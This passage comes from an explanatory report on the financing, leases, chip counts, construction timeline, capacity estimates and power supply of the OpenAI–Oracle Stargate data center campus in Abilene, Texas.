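However, some of Blue Owl's money may have come later than that. On Blue Owl's *OWL Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Lipschultz said two of the firm's businesses were taking part in the Texas project, one that invests in digital infrastructure and the net lease business, which buys buildings with triple-net leases.

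The firm's finance chief, Alan Kirshenbaum, said that one of the net lease funds would have committed nearly all its money by the end of 2025 but had paid out only about 40% by 30 June. He said it would pay out much of the rest over the next 12 to 18 months, as build-to-suit projects were completed. Kirshenbaum did not say whether this fund was investing in Abilene. If it was, and if it paid for its share only when the buildings were finished, the joint venture would have needed to draw on JPMorgan's loan sooner.

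The commitments still let Crusoe order equipment and hire contractors for all six buildings without having to raise money again for each one. But they were for a fixed amount. A 10% overrun would have required another $1.2 billion, and the partners did not disclose who had agreed to pay such costs.

### Why this was not an investment in Crusoe

The $11.6 billion went to the joint venture that owns the buildings. Lenders and investors financed one project with one tenant and did not receive shares in Crusoe. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Lochmiller's account, Crusoe earns money from the project as its developer and as a part owner that keeps its share of the rent left after debt payments.

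Buying shares in Crusoe itself is a different investment, because their value depends on all of the company's business, including its own cloud service and the data centers it hopes to build elsewhere. Crusoe raises money from shareholders separately, and in smaller amounts. Investors in its October 2025 round included Nvidia and the asset manager Fidelity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025). That round valued the whole company at less than the $11.6 billion that Crusoe and its partners had raised for six buildings five months earlier. The most recent round, in September 2026, raised $3.9 billion, according to Dina's *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (2026).

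None of the money came from Stargate, although Altman had visited Abilene earlier in May and posted a photograph of what he called "the first stargate".

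## Who buys the chips, who pays rent, and who bears a default

The joint venture repays its lenders out of Oracle's rent, and Oracle expects to cover that rent with what it earns from OpenAI. The money moves in three steps:

1. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power.
2. Oracle pays the joint venture rent for the buildings.
3. The joint venture pays interest and principal to JPMorgan and the other lenders, and its owners keep what is left.

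Each step has its own contract. As far as the companies have disclosed, OpenAI owes nothing to the joint venture or its lenders, so neither could demand payment from OpenAI if it fell behind on its payments to Oracle.

Oracle's lease runs for 15 years, according to the *Financial Times* and The Information, both of which Siegler quotes. It covers the whole campus, which Kirkland & Ellis describes as "100% long-term leased" to one company. The financing depended on a 15-year commitment from a single investment-grade customer, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview with Lochmiller.

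Oracle said on its *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* that it pays nothing on its data center leases until it receives the completed buildings and their utilities. It also buys most of the equipment very late in construction, so that it can start earning from the chips soon after paying for them.

### How many chips the campus holds

The *Financial Times* reported Oracle's $40 billion chip purchase on 23 May 2025, two days after the financing, citing several people familiar with the matter. OpenAI and Oracle did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to *Deccan Chronicle*.

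The reported 400,000 GB200 chips come to 50,000 for each of the eight buildings, the same number Crusoe gave in its release. But "chip" is ambiguous here. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) explains that a GB200 is a module that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor. An NVL72 rack holds 36 of these modules. Crusoe's release literally referred to racks, and some of the press repeated this. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas* gave the campus "up to 400,000 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 units", which would contain 28.8 million GPUs.

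Fifty thousand racks would need far more power than the campus has, but "50,000" could still mean either GPUs or modules. Comparing their power needs with the campus's supply can settle which. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 at up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies a chip's own power by 1.74 to include its share of the processors, memory, networking and other IT equipment. That gives about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or roughly 130 kilowatts for the servers in a full rack.

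| Meaning of "50,000" | GPUs per building | IT power needed | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 104 MW | 103 MW |
| Two-GPU modules | 100,000 | 209 MW | 103 MW |
| NVL72 racks | 3.6 million | about 7,500 MW | 103 MW |

The 103 MW figure fits only if the 50,000 chips are individual GPUs. An error in that figure is unlikely to change this conclusion. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, and the highest was 190 MW. With 100,000 GPUs, the computers alone would need more than that. Epoch AI also notes that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

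The whole campus therefore has room for about 400,000 GPUs, or 200,000 GB200 modules. Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI* rightly questioned whether the site could power 400,000 modules, which would need about 1,670 MW, twice the campus's IT power. The final mix of GPUs may differ from the original order, since Epoch AI estimates that the campus uses some B300s, a newer Nvidia GPU, as well as the B200s found in the GB200.

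### Why the $40 billion looks too high

Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate for the whole campus is less than the reported price of the chips alone. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a standard cost of $38 billion per GW, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Applied to Abilene's 824 MW, this gives:

| Part of the campus | Reported cost | Epoch AI's standard cost | Difference |
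|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power equipment | $15.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $40.0 billion | $21.4 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Total | $55.0 billion | $31.3 billion | $23.7 billion |

(The last $0.1 billion in Epoch AI's total is rounding.)

Nearly four fifths of the difference comes from the chips. The reported $40 billion for 400,000 GPUs is $100,000 each. Epoch AI's figure works out to about $54,000 each, including servers and networking. If the *Financial Times*'s sources were counting two-GPU modules, the price would be $50,000 per GPU, close to Epoch AI's figure. But Oracle would then have 800,000 GPUs, twice as many as Abilene can power.

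One possible explanation is that Oracle ordered 400,000 modules and intended some of them for other sites. The $40 billion may also include spare parts, storage or a later round of replacements. Or somebody may have multiplied the number of GPUs by the price of a module, an easy mistake because Crusoe's own release used the terms loosely.

Epoch AI's figure could also be wrong, because it applies the same cost per watt to every data center, and Epoch AI warns that prices vary a lot with what the buyer negotiates. Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) puts the company's total capital spending at $77 billion over the two years to May 2026, which is consistent with either number. The chips now at Abilene probably cost closer to $20 billion than $40 billion, but Oracle has not published the price.

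### What the rent might be

The companies have not disclosed Oracle's rent. The table below illustrates how it could cover the debt, using an assumed rent and the same assumed 7% interest rate as before.

| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's rent | 7.5% of the $15 billion cost | $1.13 billion |
| Interest on the loans | 7% of $9.4 billion | $0.66 billion |
| Left after interest | | $0.47 billion |
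| Return on $5.6 billion of equity | | about 8% |

Under these assumptions the rent is 1.7 times the interest. The illustration leaves out payments for Lancium's land, the owners' overheads and any repayment of principal. It also leaves out the cost of running the buildings, but the owners would bear little of that if the lease is triple-net.

Oracle uses an average rate of 5.7% to calculate the present value of its future rent payments in its accounts. The rate is not specific to Abilene, but it allows a rough check on the assumptions. At that rate, interest on $9.4 billion would be $0.54 billion a year. The joint venture probably pays more, because when it borrowed it was a new company with one tenant and an unfinished campus.

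Blue Owl's *2025 Market Outlook* (2025) gives a target of 2% annual rent increases for its net leases. If Oracle's lease has the same increases, a first-year rent of $1.13 billion would grow to about $1.48 billion in the fifteenth year, and Oracle would pay about $19.5 billion over the 15 years.

Repaying the principal would take up most of the cushion. Paying off $9.4 billion in equal installments over 15 years at 7% would cost about $1.03 billion a year. The assumed rent would cover that but leave the owners less than $0.1 billion in the first year. The joint venture is more likely to refinance the construction loans than to pay them off this way, but a new lender would probably make the same calculation.

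### OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle

In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. Payments would average $60 billion a year. The contract starts in 2027 and covers about 4.5 GW of data center capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), a summary of press reports. That is nearly four times Abilene's capacity.

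The $300 billion figure comes from the press. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements and did not find it. In June 2025, Oracle filed a notice that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in June 2027, but did not name the customer. IntuitionLabs describes a $30 billion-a-year arrangement with OpenAI for the same 4.5 GW and concludes that the September contract doubled the annual commitment. Alternatively, $30 billion may have been the revenue expected in the first year, with payments rising as Oracle opens more sites.

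An earlier agreement probably covers Abilene, at least at first, because OpenAI was using the first buildings more than a year before the $300 billion contract starts. The companies have not said how long that agreement lasts or what OpenAI pays. At $30 billion a year for 4.5 GW, Oracle would receive about $8 billion a year for a 1.2 GW campus. That is seven times the assumed rent, but Oracle also has to pay for the chips and electricity.

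The commitments around the campus have very different lengths:

| Commitment or asset | Length |
|---|---|
| Oracle's lease at Abilene | 15 years |
| OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract | 5 years, from 2027 |
| Typical construction loan | 3 to 5 years |
| Servers and chips | about 6 years (assumed) |

The six years for chips is close to the period over which large cloud companies depreciate their servers. Nvidia releases better chips much more often than that, and they can make an older chip uncompetitive while it still works.

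Oracle warns in its annual report that the length and pricing of its data center leases "typically do not align" with its customers' contracts, and that it may be unable to find another use for the space if a customer does not renew. If OpenAI's agreement for Abilene also lasts five years, Oracle would have ten years of rent left after it ended, more than $11 billion in the illustration, with no customer committed to covering it.

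### If OpenAI stops paying

Oracle loses first. It would still owe rent on eight buildings, and it would own hundreds of thousands of GPUs that were earning nothing.

Oracle would lose more on the chips than on the rent. Spread over six years, the chips cost it about $3.6 billion a year by Epoch AI's figures and $6.7 billion by the *Financial Times*'s, or three to six times the assumed rent. Oracle could rent them to someone else, but the price would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If OpenAI had lost customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies might want the chips. If demand for AI had fallen generally, Oracle would be competing with other companies trying to rent out their own chips.

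The joint venture would keep receiving rent as long as Oracle could pay it. The rent for Abilene alone would be easy to pay, because Oracle's operations brought in $32 billion of cash in the year to May 2026, nearly 30 times the assumed rent. Much of Oracle's income also has little to do with AI. Cape Fear Advisors points to the $19.8 billion a year that Oracle earns from supporting software its customers already use, a figure that has barely changed in three years.

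But OpenAI would be unlikely to default on Abilene alone. In May 2026 Oracle had committed to another $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and with terms of 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over those terms, the payments come to between $14 billion and $17 billion a year, or about half of Oracle's operating cash flow that year. Some of this space is for other customers, and Oracle does not publish the split. Oracle was already spending $23.7 billion a year more on operations and equipment than it took in, so it would have had to borrow to cover a large loss.

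OpenAI's ability to pay is uncertain, though it has improved. Its annualized revenue was almost $50 billion in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, compared with $10 billion to $12 billion in mid-2025. This is still less than the average of $60 billion a year it would owe Oracle, and OpenAI has also agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. The $122 billion it raised from investors in March 2026 would cover about two years of average payments to Oracle if it spent the money on nothing else.

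Oracle has passed on some of the risk. It said in June 2026 that customers had prepaid for or were supplying $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. If a customer that supplied its own chips failed, the customer and whoever financed the chips would bear the loss on them, but Oracle would still owe rent on the data center. This may not help Oracle much at Abilene, where it owns the chips.

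### If Oracle stops paying

If its only tenant stopped paying rent, the joint venture's owners would take the first losses. They would have to pay the interest themselves, about $55 million a month in the illustration, or let the lenders take the buildings. Across both loans, the lenders would lose principal only if the campus sold for more than 37% below its cost.

The damage from an Oracle insolvency would depend mostly on whether OpenAI was still paying Oracle. If it was, Oracle would have good reason to keep the lease, since Abilene would bring in far more than the rent. If Oracle gave up the site anyway, OpenAI would still need the computing power and might rent the buildings directly.

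The danger for the lenders is that OpenAI fails first and Oracle's losses on all its OpenAI sites then leave it unable to pay. Oracle could reject the lease in bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' rent, or about $3.4 billion in the illustration. The joint venture would have to share whatever was available with Oracle's other unsecured creditors, including the holders of most of Oracle's $130 billion of debt.

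The lenders would then depend on finding a new tenant. In the illustration, rent about 40% below Oracle's would still cover the interest. But the joint venture does not own Oracle's chips, so the new tenant might have to bring its own, which would cost several times as much as the rent. The tenant would also be negotiating in a market where two of the largest users of data centers had just failed.

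Oracle has sometimes given a landlord's lenders more protection than a lease provides. It disclosed in its annual report that it had guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026. That landlord is probably not the Abilene joint venture, because the amount matches neither of JPMorgan's loans and Oracle lists the guarantee among leases that had not begun by May 2026. Oracle was already using the first Abilene buildings by then.

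### If the chips age before the lease ends

The chips are close to certain to become outdated over 15 years, and most of the cost falls on OpenAI and Oracle. OpenAI may have to keep paying for chips that its competitors have replaced with better ones until its contract ends, unless the contract lets it renegotiate. After that, Oracle bears the cost. It can charge less for the use of the old chips or buy new ones, but it owes the same rent either way.

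Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, even as the chips have become much faster. Refilling the same buildings with new chips would therefore cost about $21 billion each time. If chips last six years, Oracle would need two or three sets during the lease, for a total of $43 billion to $64 billion, compared with less than $20 billion of rent in the illustration.

The joint venture has little exposure to this at first, because Oracle's rent does not depend on what the chips earn. Its risk comes when the lease ends. Crusoe designed the buildings for racks of about 130 kilowatts, and later generations may need more power and cooling in the same space. Oracle's annual report says that changes in technology may require it to pay for retrofits. If refitting Abilene costs more than renting a newer building, Oracle has no reason to extend the lease, and the owners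 will have to find new tenants for 15-year-old buildings. The lenders are the safest party if the joint venture has repaid most of the debt by then. If it has paid only interest, they face the same problem as the owners.

### Whether the chain spreads the risk or hides it

The case for the arrangement is that each company takes a risk it understands. Crusoe is responsible for construction. Oracle, which has run computers for large customers for decades, takes the risk on the chips and on OpenAI. The investors and lenders get a building with a long lease to an established company. Blue Owl's *Net Lease and Digital Infrastructure* argues that such a lease may pay more than a bond of similar length from the same tenant, and that the investor also has the building as security. It adds that Blue Owl's real estate business takes no risk on construction, power delivery or operating costs. That describes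 the firm's general approach, but at Abilene at least one owner did take some construction risk.

Oracle's accounts also partly support this view. No customer provided 10% or more of its revenue in the year to May 2026, so OpenAI paid it less than $6.7 billion that year. A company that gets less than a tenth of its revenue from OpenAI could survive losing it.

The 10% test covers only past revenue. Oracle's backlog of signed contracts rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in the same year, and the reported $300 billion from OpenAI would be nearly half of it. Cape Fear Advisors points out that accounting rules don't require Oracle to disclose a customer that dominates its future revenue, so an investor in the Abilene buildings can't look up how much of Oracle's ability to pay depends on OpenAI. The company's obligations have also grown much faster than its rent payments. CreditSights' *Oracle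 Lease Commits* noted that Oracle's commitments for leases yet to begin rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in a single quarter.

When Siegler counted the layers in the Abilene deal in May 2025, he suggested that OpenAI was probably paying Oracle mainly with SoftBank's money. OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since then, but the company still relies on investors to cover its losses.

Both views are partly right, because they concern different sizes of loss. If OpenAI were late with a payment, or Oracle had overpaid for one batch of chips, Oracle could absorb the cost without any effect on JPMorgan. The protection is much weaker against a collapse of OpenAI, because that would reduce Oracle's income at many sites, lower the resale value of its chips and make the Abilene buildings harder to let. A pension fund that owned Oracle bonds, a stake in a Blue Owl fund and part of the Abilene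 loan would probably see all three lose value together, even if it regarded them as separate investments.

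## June 2025 to December 2026: construction and delivery of the eight buildings

Oracle pays no rent on a building until Crusoe delivers it complete, so the joint venture's income depended first on how quickly Crusoe could build. Crusoe planned to connect the last six buildings to electricity in mid-2026. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI by 10 September 2026, and on 20 November it described the campus as "nearly complete". Most details about the months in between come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the construction of large AI data centers using satellite images and public filings.

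### The buildings and their cooling

The eight buildings are nearly identical, each with 103 MW of IT power and room for 50,000 GPUs. The second phase was planned as six more of them, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Repeating one design let Crusoe's contractors do the same work several times, and it lets outsiders judge an unfinished building's progress by comparing it with a finished one.

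Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so each building has to remove more than 100 MW of heat in a town where summer afternoons often reach 35°C. Chillers, which work like very large air conditioners, cool the closed loop of liquid. In satellite images they appear as rows of rectangular boxes with 24 fans each. Converge Digest reported that the campus also has air cooling. Air is enough for equipment that runs cooler than the GPUs.

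Many data centers use evaporating water for cooling, which takes less electricity than the closed loops at most Stargate sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Abilene's closed loops therefore save water but need more power. Epoch AI puts the facility power of each building at 147 MW, or 43% more than its IT power. It normally assumes an overhead of about 20% for companies such as Google and Amazon. At 20%, the campus would need about 990 MW instead of nearly 1,180 MW.

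### One network for all eight buildings

In October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a network design for joining up to 800,000 GPUs in several buildings into one computer. Peter Hoeschele, who runs infrastructure at OpenAI, said the design was developed and first used at Abilene.

OpenAI doesn't need such a network to answer questions from ChatGPT's users. A finished model can run on a small group of GPUs, and thousands of these groups can work side by side without exchanging anything. Training a large model is different. The model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps. In simplified form, each step goes like this:

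1. Every group of GPUs receives a different batch of text and calculates how the numbers should change to predict that text better.
2. The groups send each other their results and average them.
3. Each group makes the same changes to its own copy of the model.

No group can start the next step until it has the results from all the others, so a single slow connection can keep 100,000 GPUs waiting. Because training repeats the step many times, even short delays add up.

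Distance is one cause of delay in communication between GPUs. Oracle limits a Zettascale10 cluster to a radius of two kilometers, so no two GPUs are more than four kilometers apart. A signal in glass fiber covers that distance in about 20 microseconds, but would take 5 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 kilometers away. The Abilene site is compact enough for this limit. Oracle (2025) gives its area as 1,100 acres, or about 4.5 square kilometers.

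Broken connections are the other problem. If each of 100,000 GPUs lost its link to the network once in five years, a link would fail about every 26 minutes. When a fault stops a training run, the operator has to go back to the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since.

Oracle addresses this by connecting each GPU's network card to several switches at once, each on a separate network that Oracle calls a "plane". If one plane fails or becomes congested, traffic moves to the others and the training run continues. The design also uses two layers of switches instead of the usual three, which reduces delay and leaves more electricity for computing.

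The network makes eight neighboring buildings more useful to OpenAI than eight scattered ones. But it is part of Oracle's computing equipment, so if Oracle left, a new tenant would probably have to supply its own network as well as chips.

### Delivery against the mid-2026 plan

The table shows when the buildings started working and the total IT power in use from each date. A building counts as working once its chips are installed and OpenAI can use them.

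| Date | Event | IT power in use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Crews begin clearing land for buildings 1 and 2 | 0 MW | Satellite images |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first GB200 racks | Not known | Company statements |
| About 26 September 2025 | Building 1 is fully working | 103 MW | Company statement and satellite image |
| About 24 December 2025 | Building 2 is fully working | 206 MW | State filing and satellite image |
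| About 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 are working | 412 MW | Estimate from satellite images and an Oracle post |
| Mid-2026 | Planned completion of all eight | 824 MW planned | Plan from 2025 |
| By 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 are working | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| About 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 are working | 824 MW | Estimate from earlier construction times |

Crusoe had promised that the tenant could start moving in during the first half of 2025, and it narrowly met that deadline when the first racks arrived in June. On 30 September Crusoe announced that the first phase was "live", and Converge Digest reported that both buildings had come online. Epoch AI disputes that building 2 was online, because a satellite image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment still around it.

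The date for building 2 is approximate. Epoch AI took it from a filing with the Texas licensing department, which gave 24 December as the expected completion date for the building's four data halls. By 15 January the building looked as finished as building 1. Oracle said on 9 March 2026 that two buildings were "completely operational", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

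The second phase ran late. In March 2026 the other six buildings were still due by mid-year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. At mid-year, only about half the campus was operating. A satellite image from 28 July showed buildings 5 to 8 roofed but still under construction inside.

It is harder to tell how late Crusoe was, because its target was only to supply the buildings with power, before Oracle installed the computers. At building 1, installation took about three months from the first racks. If it took as long at the later buildings, Crusoe handed over buildings 5 and 6 around June 2026, as planned, and the last two in August or September.

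By that estimate, the delay cost the joint venture little. At the rent assumed earlier, each building earns about $12 million a month. If two buildings were two or three months late, the owners would have lost roughly $50 million to $70 million in rent, less than half a percent of the project's $15 billion. Any extra payments to contractors would add to that.

### Oracle's GPU deliveries as a check on the dates

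On the September call, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, gave figures that allow an independent check. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him as saying that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its first fiscal quarter (June to August 2026). This was 1.9 times the previous quarter's total, which was therefore about 69,000. In the table, the first two buildings are assumed to have already had their full 100,000 GPUs.

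| Period | GPUs delivered at Abilene | Running total | Buildings filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | 100,000 (assumed) | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| March to May 2026 | about 69,000 | 169,000 | 3.4 |
| June to August 2026 | 131,000 | 300,000 | 6.0 |

The total matches the six buildings that Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered. It also suggests Epoch AI's date of 23 May for buildings 3 and 4 is slightly early, because by the end of May Oracle had delivered enough GPUs to fill building 3 but less than half of building 4. Building 4 probably wasn't full until June.

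Deliveries sped up sharply over the summer. In the June to August quarter, Oracle delivered an average of about 1,400 GPUs, or 20 full racks, a day at Abilene. Oracle (2026) reported delivering more than 300,000 GPUs to all its AI customers after the end of May, so Abilene received around 40% of them.

The last two buildings needed another 100,000. At the summer's pace, Oracle would have finished delivering them in the first half of November. Epoch AI's estimate for building 8 is 1 November. It noticed that building 8 looked in March 2026 much as building 3 had looked the previous September, and it assumed that building 3 had started working seven months later, in April. Epoch AI has since changed building 3's start date to late May, an interval of eight months, so the same method would now put building 8 in late November.

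That fits Oracle's statement on 20 November that the campus was "nearly complete". The phrase might mean that only landscaping remained, or that thousands of GPUs were still missing. But Oracle issued the statement to reassure investors that it could fulfill its contract with OpenAI, so it had a strong reason to call the campus finished if it was. The last two buildings were therefore probably close to full by then, but not finished.

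### How Epoch AI estimates a data center's capacity

Companies seldom publish how much computing power a site has, and they often announce plans years ahead, so Epoch AI tries to work out what is there from satellite images. It looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images show when crews clear land and put up buildings. Epoch AI buys sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, to see details such as the number of fans on a chiller.

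The fans matter because cooling equipment has to be large enough for the heat the computers produce. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans predict how much heat a unit can remove. It then uses two formulas:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

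The "cooling overhead" allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, is about 1.43 at Abilene.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, within 1% of the figure implied by a permit. But misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a building much too small to use that much. In principle, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it.

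If Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it uses a different formula, which it trusts more:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Filings provide further checks. For example, Crusoe's air quality permit application for the first two buildings included blueprints.

Abilene is one of the better documented sites. Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW of facility power per building is based on six estimates, which ranged from 139 MW to 190 MW. Some were direct reports, and others were inferred from the cooling or the chips. Oracle's September 2026 figure confirmed the IT power.

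### The April 2026 estimate of four working buildings

It is much harder to tell from satellite images whether a building is working, because they show the roof and chillers but not the racks inside.

On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that an estimated four of the eight buildings were operational, with 0.6 GW of facility power, and projected that the campus would be complete by the end of September. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in its satellite image from 24 March, and a state filing had given a completion date for building 4 that had already passed. Oracle had confirmed only two working buildings on 9 March, but two more could have started up between then and Epoch AI's report.

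On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI then revised its timeline, moving the date buildings 3 and 4 became operational to 23 May. It now notes that the March image showed fewer cars beside those two buildings than beside the first two, a sign that they were not yet fully staffed. Oracle's delivery figures support the revision, since filling buildings 3 and 4 would have taken 100,000 GPUs and Oracle delivered only about 69,000 at Abilene from the beginning of March to the end of May.

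For a few weeks, Epoch AI credited the campus with twice the computing power it had. It had the size of the buildings right and was wrong only about the timing. The estimate for buildings 7 and 8 has the same weakness because it also relies on how the buildings looked from outside. The revised date for buildings 3 and 4 was a guess too, based partly on the roughly 16 months building 1 had taken after land clearing.

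### About a million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI puts the computing power of the full campus at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, a unit used to compare sites with different chips. The Nvidia H100 was the standard AI chip before the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Numbers stored in 8 bits are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers used for the Top500 ranking of scientific supercomputers, but they are faster to process and precise enough for training most leading AI models.

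The GPUs at Abilene can each do about 5,000 trillion such operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100. Each therefore counts as roughly 2.55 H100s, and 400,000 of them are equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s. These speeds are theoretical maximums that no real training run reaches.

Oracle's figure for Zettascale10 is 16 zettaFLOPS, or 16 billion trillion operations per second, about eight times Epoch AI's total of about 2 billion trillion for Abilene. Oracle counted twice as many GPUs as Abilene holds and four times as many operations per second from each one. It was probably counting operations on even simpler 4-bit numbers and including sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed on Nvidia's data sheets but does not help with most work.

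By IT power, the campus was third among the sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Epoch AI updated on 6 November:

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Abilene's 824 MW is the maximum its computers could draw, and it includes the two buildings that Oracle had not yet confirmed.

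The order of the three is uncertain. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 680 MW to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. The Abilene figure is probably more reliable because it agrees with Oracle's. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so it could have missed a larger site, though a data center of this size is difficult to hide.

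Abilene will fall in the ranking as other sites grow. The buildings next door are for Microsoft, so they do not count toward OpenAI's campus. Newer chips will also do more computing with the same electricity. In April, Epoch AI expected Oracle's next large site for OpenAI, in neighboring Shackelford County, to provide 4.2 million H100-equivalents from about 2 GW of facility power, roughly two and a half times as much computing per gigawatt as Abilene.

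### Training GPT-6 Astra

On the September call, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Magouyrk said OpenAI had trained the model at Abilene. Oracle repeated this in November, calling the model "Astra-6".

OpenAI trained and served the model on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), a summary of an announcement by Nvidia and Oracle. That is a little over a quarter of the campus's final 400,000 GPUs, but more than two buildings can hold. If the whole cluster was at Abilene, it occupied at least three buildings. This is some evidence that the network between the buildings works as Oracle intended, although "trained and served" does not establish how many of the GPUs were used for training at the same time.

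OpenAI's use of Oracle had changed a lot since June 2024, when OpenAI planned to keep all pre-training on Microsoft's computers. Oracle has not said whether OpenAI did the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra at Abilene or only later stages, such as teaching the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The later stages can also need a lot of computing, but they depend less on having every GPU in one place.

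OpenAI may not train its leading models at Abilene for long. In November, Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, at Shackelford within weeks. If OpenAI moves its largest training runs there, it could use Abilene mainly to run finished models. Running them still requires the GPUs and electricity but benefits much less from a single network across eight buildings.

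## Electricity, water, taxes and jobs in Abilene

The campus, in a city of about 126,000 people, can draw nearly 1.2 GW of electricity once all eight buildings are working. Most of the electricity comes from ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, through two substations that lower the voltage from the long-distance lines. The site also has its own gas-fired power plant.

### Two substations and a gas plant

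The smaller substation dates from 2022 and has supplied up to 200 MW since an expansion in 2024. The larger one, with a capacity of 1 GW, was unfinished in September 2025 but looked complete in a satellite image from late July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI considers 200 MW enough for the first two buildings. But by its estimate each building can draw 147 MW, and the computers in the two buildings could use 206 MW, not counting cooling. The table compares demand at full load with the supply from the smaller substation and the gas plant.

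| Date | Buildings working | Demand at full load | Beyond the 200 MW substation | Beyond the substation and gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 147 MW | None | None |
| December 2025 | 2 | 294 MW | 94 MW | None |
| June 2026 | 4 | 588 MW | 388 MW | 28 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 882 MW | 682 MW | 322 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 (estimated) | 1,176 MW | 976 MW | 616 MW |

The larger substation was therefore almost certainly supplying power by September 2026. The previous winter, the campus probably needed the gas plant whenever both buildings were busy.

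The plant can generate 360.5 MW, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*. Crusoe built it between December 2024 and January 2026, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy research firm Cleanview. It has ten turbines, five from GE Vernova and five from a subsidiary of Caterpillar. A draft of the site's *Federal Operating Permit* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's pollution regulator, also lists 62 emergency diesel generators whose ratings total about 170 MW. The permit holder is the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, not the joint venture, so it is unclear whether the $15 billion paid for the plant.

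### Whether the gas plant is only for backup

Crusoe's permit application described the turbines as providing "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. Oracle (2025) said in a September fact sheet that the plant would "ultimately" be for backup. Crusoe has since told the news outlet that published Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* that the turbines will provide only backup power. Floodlight's thermal camera showed at least one turbine running in late March 2026, although that could have been a test.

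Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been a main source of power at first and would move to backup once the grid connection was ready. This explanation fits the dates of the substations best, and records of how many hours the turbines have run would confirm or refute it. As backup, the plant could keep only two of the eight buildings running at full load, or three with the diesel generators, so most of the campus would have to shut down in a long power cut.

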